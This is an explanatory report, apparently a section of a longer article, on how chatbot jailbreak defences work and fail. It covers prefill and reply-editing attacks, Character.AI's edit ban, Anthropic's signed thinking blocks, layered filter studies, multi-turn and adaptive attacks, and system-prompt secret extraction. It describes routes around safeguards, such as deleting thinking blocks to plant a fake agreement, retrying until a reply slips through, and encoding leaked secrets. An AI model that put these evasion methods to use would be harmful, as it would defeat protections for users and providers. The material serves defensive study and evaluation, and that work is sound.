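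Zhang, Estornell and colleagues avoid retraining by using the model's existing ability to refuse at the start of a reply. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, their method makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses in the copy, the software stops the real reply. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after prefills of 500 tokens.

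A second version reads the model's activations at the inserted marker, much like the activation probes in the previous section. It stopped nearly all harmful replies from the open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. These results suggest that a model can continue a harmful answer even when its activations clearly show that the answer is harmful.

Most of the evidence for recovery training comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how well the same methods work on the largest commercial chatbots.

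### Which checks would notice an edit?

Suppose the cinema's customer changes the chatbot's refusal to "I'm happy to discuss spoilers" and then writes "Go on, then." The table shows which checks would detect this edit and which would detect a prefill.

| Check | Changed earlier reply | Prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the newest message | No | No |
| Filter on the whole history | Only if the text looks suspicious | Only if the filter receives the prefill and it looks suspicious |
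| Output moderation | No, but it may catch the spoiler | No, but it may catch the spoiler |
| Comparison with the provider's own record | Yes, if the provider kept the original | Yes, because the model didn't write it |

"Go on, then" is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks only the newest message has nothing to flag. A filter that checks the whole history also receives the false reply, but it may not flag it because a chatbot could easily have written those words. Output moderation can stop the spoiler without detecting the edit. An exchange classifier can check the output in context, but it can't establish who wrote the earlier text.

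Only comparing the chatbot's replies with a stored record can reliably detect a one-word change. Because the comparison doesn't interpret the change, it can't distinguish a made-up agreement to discuss spoilers from a corrected spelling mistake. It also can't check replies from another company's model if the conversation began there, because it has no record of them.

### Legitimate reasons to edit

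Many edits are unrelated to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, recommended prefills for controlling the format of an answer. If the developer starts the reply with an opening curly bracket, the model skips its usual introduction and writes JSON, a data format that other software can read. The guide also suggested prefilling a character's name to keep the model in character during a long role-play.

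Collaborative fiction depends on editing in a similar way. A writer who dislikes a paragraph in the chatbot's story can rewrite it, and the next paragraph will follow from the new version. If the edits didn't reach the model, it would continue from the old version.

Correcting a mistake can also improve later answers, because the model tends to build on whatever is in the conversation. If the cinema's chatbot gives the wrong starting time, a developer may prefer to correct the reply rather than leave both times in the history. The experiment with borrowed reasoning offers some support. When Peng and colleagues gave their weakest model reasoning from a safer one, its share of safe replies rose from 14% to 51%. The same reasoning made another model, which was already very safe, less safe, so the replacement text has to be better than what the model would have written.

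Safety researchers also use edited conversations to test how a model behaves in situations it would rarely reach by itself. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently if it detects the edit, which could make the test misleading.

Developers may need to edit a long conversation because it no longer fits in the context window or costs too much to process. They can delete old replies or replace them with a summary. With Anthropic's compaction feature, the server summarises the conversation and the developer sends the summary in later requests instead of the original messages. A rule that every earlier reply must match the original exactly would also block compaction, unless the provider exempted its own summaries.

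## How do platforms limit response editing, and what do the limits leave open?

A company can stop people from editing replies in its chatbot app by removing the edit button. Character.AI, a service where people chat with bots that play fictional characters, did this for teenagers in December 2024. An API provider can't do this because developers send the conversation history themselves, so the provider has to check or reject that history.

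### Character.AI's ban on edits by teenagers

Before Character.AI banned editing of bots' replies, users could rewrite a reply and the bot would take the change into account in later responses, according to TechCrunch's *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens*. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* explains that editing let users add content the company might otherwise have blocked. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes the ban as a way to stop teenagers evading limits on suggestive content. TechCrunch reports the ban as if it covered all users, but the other two articles present it as a rule for minors.

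An edit of this kind can weaken output moderation as well as refusals. The output classifier checks what the model writes, so it may never check the words a user types over a reply. Those words become part of the conversation history and make similar replies more likely. The classifier still checks later replies, but it has to catch more harmful ones because the model refuses less often.

Character.AI announced the ban days after parents filed a second lawsuit over harm to minors, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). It also moved under-18s to a separate model with stricter limits, especially on romantic content. The company said harmful replies often occur because users try to elicit them, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. It therefore planned to end the conversations of users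 who submitted forbidden content.

The teenagers' model has additional, more conservative classifiers, and teenagers can choose from fewer characters, according to the company rules quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*. The ban on editing supports these measures, because even a strict model might continue from a romantic reply that the user wrote for it. But Character.AI made all the changes together, so it would be hard to tell how much the ban contributed.

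The ban also depended on knowing who was under 18. Users reported their own age, although the site tried to stop anyone who failed the age check from entering a new one. A teenager who falsely claimed to be an adult on the first attempt would have kept the edit button.

Character.AI went much further the following year. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit further. It planned to let teenagers make videos and stories with the characters instead. The company said it was responding at least partly to questions from regulators.

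Character.AI also introduced a system that estimates users' ages from the types of character they chat with and other data, according to The Verge's *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the end of open-ended chats a "good first step". But she said the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages, or addressed the effect on young users who had become emotionally dependent on the characters.

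### Getting round a missing edit button

If a platform doesn't let users edit the chatbot's replies, they can still ask the chatbot to rewrite its last one. Banning editing is useful mainly because the model then writes the new version itself, so it can refuse, and output moderation can check the result.

The user can also paste into their own message an invented transcript in which the chatbot has already agreed to something. The software labels this text as the user's, which is a cue the model can use to discount it. A filter on the newest message also checks the transcript, though it would miss an edit to an earlier reply. But the transcript can still influence the model.

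If the app lets users regenerate replies, they can keep trying until they get one they like. In the cinema example from the previous section, the chatbot gives away the ending by the route described there with probability 0.0009. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one such spoiler in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)ⁿ

This is about 8.6% for 100 attempts and 59% for 1,000. Few people would try 1,000 times by hand, and the platform can limit the number of attempts.

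A more practical method is to generate a few replies at each turn and continue from the most accommodating one. Every reply in the resulting history is genuine, so comparing it with the provider's record would reveal no edits. Output moderation is more useful against this method because it checks every new reply.

### Claude's ban on prefills

The simplest way for an API to limit response editing is to reject prefills. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, both models return an error if a request includes one, as Claude Fable 5 already did. The guide tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. It gives no reason for the ban, so it is unclear whether the ban is meant as a defence against jailbreaks.

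Whatever the purpose, the model has to write its own opening again. Suppose the cinema's customer asks the chatbot to begin with "In the final scene", and the model complies 5% of the time. The probability of a spoiler by this route is then

0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

This is 50 times higher than without the request but 20 times lower than with a prefill. The 5% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how well the developer trained the model to decline such requests.

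Developers who used prefills to get JSON can instead use Anthropic's structured outputs, which make a reply follow a format the developer defines. Those who used prefills to keep a chatbot in character have to rely on instructions, which the model may not always follow.

Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects requests that force it to use a particular tool, such as a search of a company's help pages. Forcing a tool call also let developers decide what the model would do before it wrote anything. Anthropic suggests instead adding a message that tells Claude to begin its response with the tool call, so developers again have to instruct the model where they could previously control its reply.

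A developer can still send prefills to an older model that accepts them, until the provider retires it. An attacker who moves to an older model will usually get less capable answers. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and its *Claude Platform release notes* state that all requests to the model now return an error.

### Why Anthropic protects thinking blocks

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a check on the conversation history. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* says the check is meant to prevent distillation, the copying of a model by training another one on its outputs. People who distil a model especially want its reasoning, so the API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks. But a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

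Anthropic says distillation campaigns commonly alter earlier turns and may use thousands of fake accounts. Its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes another defence, safeguards that may decline requests that push the model to reproduce its internal reasoning.

The help article doesn't present the check as a defence against jailbreaks. It does link the check indirectly to misuse, because a copied model can acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. A jailbreak defence on Claude has no effect on requests sent to the copy.

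### How the check works

Suppose the cinema builds its chatbot on Claude Fable 5.1, and a customer asks how a film ends. The model reasons about the question and declines to answer. The API returns the refusal along with an encrypted thinking block and a signature, a code the provider can later use to check for tampering.

When the customer writes again, the cinema's software sends back the system prompt, the list of tools, the earlier messages and the thinking block, followed by the new message. The API uses the signature to check whether anything before the block has changed since the model produced it. It also checks whether the current model can read the block. An older version of the check, described in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, verified only that Claude had generated the block.

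A simplified signature (not Anthropic's actual formula) could work like this:

s = F(K, c, b)

Here b is the thinking block, c is everything that came before it, and K is a secret key that only the provider knows. On the next turn, the developer sends back b and the signature s along with the conversation, which is now c′. The provider computes F(K, c′, b) and compares the result with s. If c′ differs from c by even one letter, the two values will almost certainly not match. Without K, the developer can't compute a valid signature for the edited conversation.

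A provider that keeps only the key, and not the original conversation, can therefore use a signature to detect a one-word edit, as long as the edit comes before a signed block.

The developer guide that shares the help article's title, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, lists which changes cause a mismatch. The table shows some of them.

| Change since the previous request | Do later thinking blocks stay valid? |
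|---|---|
| Adding messages at the end | Yes |
| Changing the maximum length of the reply | Yes |
| Removing thinking blocks from the start of the history | Yes |
| Having Anthropic's server summarise old messages | Yes |
| Editing, reordering or deleting an earlier message | No |
| Changing the system prompt | No |
| Editing or removing a tool | No |
| Removing a thinking block from the middle of the history | No |
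| Using a link to an image that has since changed | No |

The API excludes thinking blocks from the text it compares, but each block records the one before it. A developer can therefore remove the oldest blocks, but removing one from the middle invalidates every later block.

If the API finds a mismatch, it normally rejects the request and identifies the first invalid block. Sending the same request again produces the same error. The developer can instead have the API drop that block and all the thinking blocks after it. The model then replies without that earlier reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't charge for the dropped blocks.

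### Which models and accounts the check covers

Anthropic enforces the check by default as follows.

| Model | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No |

Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't run the check. When somebody with an older account edits a conversation on Fable 5.1, the API records the mismatch but acts on it only if the developer has turned on enforcement. The same account rules apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

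Anthropic started enforcement with new accounts because it found the most distillation-related abuse there. This also gave established customers time to adapt their software. But a company that sells software to other developers could miss the errors its customers get on new accounts, since its own older account may work normally. Anthropic advises these companies to turn on enforcement and test their products.

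A model can read thinking blocks only from certain other models. Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5's reasoning, for example, but Opus 5 can't read Fable 5.1's. So if a safety classifier stops a request to Fable 5.1 and an older model takes over, the older model has to continue without Fable 5.1's reasoning.

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the block must also come from the same account or a linked one. This makes it harder for distillers to move conversations to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. If a block fails either test, the API drops it and processes the request without it.

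### What developers can still edit

The check protects only the conversation before a thinking block. A developer who removes all the thinking blocks can change every earlier reply, because no signature is left to compare. Anthropic recommends removing them as a temporary fix for software that causes errors. The guide's rule is only that developers shouldn't keep a thinking block after rewriting what came before it.

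The cinema's developer could therefore replace the chatbot's refusal with "I'm happy to discuss spoilers", remove the thinking block, and send the customer's next message. The model would receive the false reply as its own. It would also lose the reasoning behind its refusal, which might make it more likely to comply. The platform also accepts an invented conversation, since it never had any thinking blocks. Anthropic's migration guide includes one in an example request for Fable 5.1, with a reply from an online shop's assistant.

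The newest reply seems to be exempt even if the developer keeps its thinking block, because the reply comes after the block and the API compares only what came before it. As Anthropic describes the rule, a mismatch would arise only if the developer changed that reply again after the model had produced another thinking block.

The check is more useful against attacks on the reasoning itself, such as the planted reasoning in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Even the older signature makes these attacks harder on Claude, because a developer can't pass off invented reasoning as a thinking block Claude generated.

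The newer check also prevents a developer from moving genuine reasoning into a different conversation. Suppose a film magazine's system prompt allows spoilers, and Claude reasons that it may describe an ending. If somebody copied that thinking block into the cinema's conversation, the system prompts wouldn't match. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the check is meant to stop people from replaying reasoning under different and possibly adversarial instructions. This should block one kind of jailbreak, but people who want a forbidden answer can still edit the visible replies.

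### The cost to developers

The check also affects developers who have ordinary reasons to edit a conversation. Some programs update the system prompt on every turn with the current time or the number of tokens left. Others add a reminder to one request and delete it from the next so reminders don't accumulate. Both practices invalidate later thinking blocks, even though neither edits the model's responses.

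Anthropic offers other ways to do most of these things.

| Previous practice | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the system prompt during a conversation | Adding a new system message at the point where something changes |
| Adding a reminder and deleting it later | Sending a reminder that applies to one turn and stays in the history at no cost |
| Changing the list of tools | Listing all the tools at the start, then enabling or withdrawing them with messages |
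| Summarising old messages in the developer's software | Having Anthropic's server write the summary |
| Linking to an image that may change | Uploading a fixed copy |

The server's summaries don't cause a mismatch, because the API compares the conversation as the developer sent it, not the server's shortened version. Developers can also keep writing their own summaries if they start the next request with the summary and leave out the old turns and thinking blocks. Anthropic says this method performs about as well as more elaborate ones for most tasks.

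Several of the replacements are still in beta. The replacements also require developers to change working software, and none lets a developer rewrite one earlier reply without consequences. If a novelist changes a paragraph in the middle of a long story, the application can still send the new version to the model, but it has to drop the later thinking blocks. The model then has to plan the story again, which can take many more output tokens.

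Pricing also gives developers a reason to leave the conversation history unchanged. If the beginning of a conversation is the same as before, Anthropic can reuse its stored computations and charge less. On Fable 5.1, reused input costs $0.25 per million tokens and ordinary input costs $10. Rereading an unchanged 100,000-token conversation therefore costs about 2.5 cents, but editing the first message raises that to nearly $1. The difference might discourage a developer with thousands of customers, but it is a small expense for an attacker who wants one forbidden answer.

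### Keeping the history on the server

A provider could prevent edits more completely by storing the conversation and accepting only new messages. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer stored conversations, but neither requires developers to use them. The following table compares the possible designs.

| Where the history comes from | Can the developer change an earlier reply? | What the provider must keep |
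|---|---|---|
| The developer sends it | Yes | Nothing |
| The developer sends it with signed thinking blocks | Yes, but any later blocks become invalid | A secret key |
| The provider stores it and accepts only new messages | No | The whole conversation |
| The developer runs a downloaded model | Yes | Nothing |

Storing conversations on the provider's servers would work as a defence only if it were compulsory. If developers can also submit their own histories, somebody can copy a stored conversation, change a reply and send it as a new one. A provider that refused submitted histories would also prevent developers from continuing a conversation begun on another company's model or starting one with sample replies. Even then, users could paste an invented transcript into a message.

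Compulsory storage also requires the provider to keep private conversations for as long as the developer might continue them. A signature avoids this, so it is a better fit for customers who don't want the provider to keep their data. However, Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.1 unless it expressly authorises an exception.

People who run a downloaded model control the conversation history. A company that hosts the same model can forbid edits to that history on its own service, but a determined user can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

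### Establishing who wrote a reply

Editing also makes it harder to establish what a chatbot said. In an ordinary API request, the sender chooses which text to label "assistant", so the label doesn't prove that the model wrote it. Anthropic's signature on the thinking block is evidence that the model wrote that block, but the visible reply has no separate signature. In an app with an edit button, a screenshot or saved conversation may look the same whether the model or the user wrote a sentence.

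When somebody complains about a harmful reply, neither the user nor the company can use the conversation to prove who wrote it if the app has overwritten the original. A platform that allows editing can keep the original reply, every edited version, and a record of who made each change. But the company would hold this evidence, so an outside investigator would need access to it in a dispute.

Watermarks can provide some evidence even without such a record. Anthropic watermarks text generated by Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Text watermarks usually make slight statistical changes to the model's choice of words, so they need a fairly long passage to be reliable. A watermark could help show that Claude wrote most of a long reply, but it probably wouldn't reveal that a user had changed "no" to "yes".

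A platform could also tell the model about the edit. The software could send the original reply along with the edited version and a note that the user prefers the edit. A novelist could then keep revising a story, and the model could more easily distinguish the user's corrections from text it generated. It might still follow a harmful edit, because the note doesn't force it to disregard the text. Sending both versions would also make long conversations more expensive.

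## Which layer blocks more jailbreaks in controlled tests?

Developers usually test their defences separately, with different attacks, chatbots and judges, so their results can't show whether prompt filters or output checks stop more jailbreaks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran the same attacks against both. They evaluated 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences included methods that rewrite the prompt, but not limits on response editing.

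### How the comparison worked

Luo and Han first ran the attacks on six chatbots without added defences. They sorted the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of attempts at each forbidden goal, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. Otherwise, an attack can look stronger only because it gets more tries.

Luo and Han used 100 forbidden goals and counted a goal as jailbroken if the judge model labelled at least one of the answers harmful. They also labelled a sample of the answers themselves, and the judge agreed with them on 82% of those from undefended chatbots and 90% of those from defended ones.

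Luo and Han dropped one group of attacks, which asked the chatbot to play a fixed character, because on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 these did worse than asking directly for the forbidden content. They kept five attacks from the other four groups. Two add text that a computer has optimised to prevent refusals, and one tells the chatbot not to use common refusal phrases. Another hides the request among other questions or in a game, and the last has a second language model rewrite the request.

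They then tested the defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two chatbots from 2023. Each of the five attacks succeeded on at least 91% of goals when these chatbots had no added defence, which left plenty of room to measure an improvement. For each attack and chatbot, they calculated the relative reduction

(A − A′) / A

where A is the attack success rate without the defence and A′ the rate with it. If a defence lowers the rate from 50% to 10%, for example, the reduction is 80%. A defence's overall score is the average of these reductions.

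Luo and Han used AlpacaEval, the comparison test that Qi and colleagues also used, to measure how much the defences worsen answers for ordinary users. A false refusal usually loses the comparison, so it lowers the chatbot's score. They report the average percentage change in this score on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

### The same guard model in both positions

WildGuard, the open guard model from 2024, can check either prompts or responses. Filtering prompts reduced attack success by 79.9% and the AlpacaEval score by 9.6%, while checking responses reduced them by 70.8% and 6.8%, respectively. Meta reported the same trade-off for its own guard model.

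The averages hide a large difference between attacks. The table shows the reduction for each one, averaged over the two chatbots.

| Attack | WildGuard on prompts | WildGuard on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Template with optimised text | 100% | 82% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 97% | 82% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 98% | 92% |
| Request hidden among questions or in a game | 76% | 38% |
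| Request rewritten by a language model | 29% | 61% |

The prompt filter did better on the first four attacks, perhaps because their prompts look unusual. Against the rewritten requests, the output check blocked about twice as many as the filter did. A language model can make a request look innocent, but the answer still has to contain the forbidden content for the attack to succeed. If Luo and Han had included more attacks of this kind, the output check might have had the better average.

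The prompt filter also held up better against repeated attempts. An attack with a fixed template sends the same prompt each time, so the filter will normally give the same verdict, but the chatbot's response changes, which gives the attacker another chance to get one past the output check. On Vicuna, the template with optimised text got past the output check on 6.2% of goals in an average run. Over 15 runs, it got past the output check at least once on 24% of goals, but never got past the prompt filter.

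Luo and Han also published success rates for an average run, in which the attacker tries each variant of an attack once. With these rates, the average reduction is 86.1% for the prompt filter and 84.6% for the output check. The gap is 1.5 points, compared with nine in the headline figures, so a platform that limits retries should expect a smaller difference between the two positions.

In this study, output checks read the prompt together with the completed response, as an exchange classifier does. The result doesn't show how well WildGuard would do if it read only the response or classified it during streaming.

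### Several checks together

No single filter in the study matched the best combinations. Four prompt filters together reduced successful jailbreaks by 95.4%, the highest result for prompt filters alone, compared with 87.6% for four output checks. The best combination of both layers reached 98.2% but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 14.3%. Luo and Han recommended combinations that lowered the score less. The table lists three of these, along with their strongest recommended sets of prompt filters and output checks.

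| Checks | Reduction in attack success | Loss in AlpacaEval score | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt filters (Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard) | 86.7% | 9.6% | −0.02 s |
| Three prompt filters | 94.2% | 9.9% | +0.27 s |
| Three output checks | 86.7% | 8.9% | +1.85 s |
| Two prompt filters and two output checks | 94.6% | 7.8% | +0.48 s |
| Two prompt filters, a safety reminder and three output checks | 97.4% | 9.2% | +2.16 s |

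In the table, three prompt filters do almost as well as two prompt filters with two output checks. The main advantage of using both layers is a smaller loss in answer quality, 7.8% instead of 9.9%, but this difference is modest, and Luo and Han don't give margins of error.

Much of the delay from the three output checks comes from GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The other two checks alone added only 0.13 seconds and still reduced attack success by 83.7%. The small time saving in the first row probably comes from blocked prompts, which need no reply.

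Luo and Han measured these times on a data-centre chip with Llama 3.1 8B as the chatbot. The times include the whole response, so they understate the inconvenience in an app that normally streams its answers.

The safety reminder in the last row is text added around the user's prompt that tells the chatbot to answer responsibly. By itself, it reduced attack success by only 18.1%. When Luo and Han added it to two prompt filters and three output checks, success with the hidden request fell from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5. But success with the rewritten request rose from 1% to 5% on Vicuna and from 1% to 7% on GPT-3.5. A defence's effect can therefore depend on which other defences are used with it, so a developer has to test the complete combination.

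### Why two layers stop less than expected

The combination of two prompt filters and two output checks also shows how far the layers make the same mistakes. The prompt filters alone reduced attack success by 82.3%, and the output checks alone by 83.7%. If their failures were independent, together they would achieve

1 − (1 − 0.823) × (1 − 0.837) = 0.971

or a reduction of 97.1%. The measured reduction was 94.6%. The difference looks small, but the attacker cares about what remains. The combination left 5.4% of the original attack success, nearly twice the predicted 2.9%.

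One possible reason is that a goal that is hard to recognise as harmful in the prompt may also be hard to recognise in the response, so the same attacks get past both layers. Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the layers fail independently.

Averaging over different attacks can also produce a gap, even without shared blind spots. Suppose two layers each stop all of attack A and 60% of attack B. Each stops 80% on average, so the formula predicts 96% for the pair. If the layers fail independently on B, the pair stops all of A and 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of B, so the true average is 92%.

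Luo and Han's results for individual attacks show roughly how much each cause matters. Applying the formula separately to every attack and chatbot, then averaging, gives a predicted reduction of 96.3%. Averaging different attacks before applying the formula therefore explains about 0.8 points of the 2.5-point gap.

The prompt filters and output checks seem to fail against the hidden request on many of the same goals. Averaged over the two chatbots, the attack succeeded on 20% of goals against the prompt filters alone, about 56% against the output checks alone, and 18% against both together. If the two layers failed independently, it would have succeeded on about 11%. The output checks alone blocked the attack on many goals, but mostly ones where the prompt filters would also have blocked it.

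About 0.9 points of the gap come from two attacks that the prompt filters alone had stopped completely, but under which the pair let through between 1% and 3% of goals. Adding an output check can't unblock a prompt, so these extra successes probably come from variation between runs or a difference in the set-up rather than from shared blind spots.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) measures the overlap more directly by reporting how many of the prompts that got past an input check were caught at the output.

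| Defence | Prompts missed at the input | Share of those caught at the output | Overall defence success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

The overall figure for Llama Guard 4, for example, is 1 − 0.408 × (1 − 0.137), or 64.8%. In Luo and Han's combination, by contrast, the output checks removed about 70% of the attack success that remained after the prompt filters. Luo and Han used different models at the two stages, whereas in the other test OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4 each checked both prompts and responses. A second check by the same classifier may add little if it repeats the first check's mistakes.

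This comparison isn't conclusive, however. If a chatbot refuses a prompt that the input check missed, the output check has nothing harmful to catch, and its detection rate will look low. *GuardrailAgent* also presents its own system as the best of the three. That system is much slower than the checks in Luo and Han's study, averaging 6.8 seconds to check the prompt and 3.6 seconds to check the response.

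### Newer chatbots and false refusals

Luo and Han retested their three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reasoning turned off. They used 200 forbidden goals, most of them new, and measured false refusals with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that superficially resemble harmful ones. Without added defences, neither chatbot refused any of the harmless prompts.

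| Checks | Attack reduction, GPT-5.4-mini | False refusals, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack reduction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | False refusals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt filters | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Two prompt filters and two output checks | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% |
| Two prompt filters, a safety reminder and three output checks | 100% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% |

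A false refusal rate of 8% means 20 of the 250 prompts were blocked. Luo and Han say many of these were extreme borderline cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. The rate on ordinary conversations should be much lower.

The two measures of harm to ordinary users gave different results. The pair of prompt filters made the fewest false refusals on XSTest but lowered the AlpacaEval score the most, by 6.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other combinations changed that score by no more than 2.5%, and one raised it slightly on GPT-5.4-mini. A filter can do well on one test and badly on the other because XSTest contains harmless questions that look alarming, while AlpacaEval contains general instructions.

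The averages for attack reduction can also mislead. On GPT-5.4-mini, the two prompt filters let through 44 successes across all five attacks, while the four checks let through only three. All but one of the 44 came from the rewritten request, which succeeded on 43 of 200 goals against the prompt filters but never against the four checks. Yet the average reductions were close, at 90.4% for the prompt filters and 92.3% for the four checks.

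The scores are close because the averaging gives equal weight to strong and weak attacks. One attack, a type of optimised text, succeeded on only four goals even without a defence. The four checks let one of these through, so the reduction for that attack was only 75%, which lowered their average. A platform worried about its worst weakness would need to know the highest remaining success rate as well as the average reduction.

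Luo and Han used small models for this test. In pilot runs on the most advanced commercial chatbots, existing safeguards already kept attack success close to zero, so they couldn't measure much improvement. The test therefore shows that the combinations can work on newer chatbots, but not how much they would add to the strongest ones.

### Attacks over several turns

Luo and Han's attacks each use a single message. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks that build up to a forbidden request over a conversation, using 159 harmful behaviours. The attacker could read each reply and, depending on the method, change the next message, retry or start again.

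The test's rules greatly affected their results. Reducing one attack's search budget cut its success rate on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 30.8%. Requiring all three judges to agree that an answer was harmful cut another attack's rate from 86.8% to 17.6%. With a limited budget and all three judges, the strongest attack on GPT-4o succeeded 67.3% of the time, and the strongest on GPT-5 succeeded 25.2% of the time.

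Zhang and colleagues then combined parts of two attacks into a stronger one and tested it against three added defences. Backtranslation and Aligner transform the chatbot's input or output. NBF follows the conversation and tries to keep it from moving towards unsafe content. The table shows the attack's success rates. The figures without an added defence come from a separate experiment, so small differences between them and the other figures mean little.

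| Chatbot | No added defence | Backtranslation | Aligner | NBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

None of these defences reduced attack success by much, so Luo and Han's percentages may not apply to longer conversations. But the two studies tested different defences, so the number of turns may not be the only reason their results differ. Zhang and colleagues didn't test prompt filters or output checks like WildGuard.

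An output check might do better than a prompt filter against multi-turn attacks, unless the attacker also spreads the answer over several replies. Testing this would require running the same guard model on both prompts and responses throughout an attack.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on chatbots without added defences. They could therefore have excluded attacks that were only moderately good at persuading a chatbot but very good at getting past a filter. They considered choosing attacks by how well they worked against particular defences, but this could have biased the test against those defences. Testing every attack against every defence would have taken too many resources.

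The results mostly show how well the defences stop attacks that weren't designed to beat them. Luo and Han cite Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who found that adaptive attacks defeat many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A filter's score on a fixed set of attacks can therefore be much higher than its score against attackers who can study it, as participants in Anthropic's reward programmes could.

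Even an attack that works by general trial and error can do much better than a fixed prompt. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested moderation classifiers against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model reads the chatbot's reply and its harmfulness score, then revises the request. With up to three rounds of 15 parallel attempts, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B with no added defence.

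When Yeo and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation classifier to both prompts and responses, the PAIR attack still succeeded more than half the time. It also did so when they used Llama Guard 3, which read the prompt and response together. By Luo and Han's measure, each classifier reduced attack success by less than 43%. Against Luo and Han's five attacks, Llama Guard 3 alone reduced it by 67%.

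The OpenAI classifier also sharply increased refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. Luo and Han eliminated it as an output check before running the attacks because it lowered AlpacaEval scores by 16.6%, more than any other they considered.

Yeo and colleagues tested the classifiers as alternatives to their own method, which trains the chatbot to work out the user's intention before answering. Their result is evidence that off-the-shelf moderation can fail against repeated, revised attempts. The classifier comparison used only one small chatbot, and it didn't test long conversations, because PAIR produces a separate prompt for each attempt.

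### An output filter that leaked nothing

An output filter did much better in a test with a narrower task. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database identifier and an escalation code. They had another language model try to extract the secrets, revising its attacks based on the chatbot's replies. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

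The output filter used ordinary code to search each response for text from the system prompt and blocked any response that contained it. Deep and colleagues ran three campaigns of 5,000 attacks each against this filter alone and three more against all their defences combined. They recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six campaigns of 5,000 make 30,000.

Every defence without an output filter leaked something. The researchers tested most of them one at a time, for up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each, and stopped a test once a leak was nearly complete. The prompt filter, which combined a list of suspicious patterns with a language model, failed after 39 rounds. Instructions in the system prompt not to reveal credentials failed after 49 rounds. Placing security rules at both the beginning and end of the prompt worked for longer, failing after 277 rounds.

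That last defence shows why a short test can be misleading. In a 25-round test, only 0.4% of its results were leaks, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst in the longer test scored 0.95. The attacker generally found little for many rounds and then suddenly succeeded, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that the defence was strong.

The output filter had a much easier task than one that has to recognise harmful advice. Suppose the cinema from the earlier sections puts a staff discount code in its chatbot's system prompt. If S is the set of secrets, the filter can use a simple rule:

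block the response y if y contains any string s in S

The filter searches for the code without interpreting the conversation, so arguing that the code is harmless has no effect. It could search for a different code without retraining. But a platform can't list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon, just as the cinema can't list every sentence that gives away the ending of a film.

Even for secrets, the result depends on what counts as a leak. Deep and colleagues' scoring program also searched for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter was designed to block almost exactly what the program counted as a leak. If the cinema's chatbot spelled out the discount code with a space between the letters, both could miss it, though the customer could still easily use the code. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that reworded and encoded leaks could escape detection, so the zero shows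 only that the filter reliably stopped exact copies.

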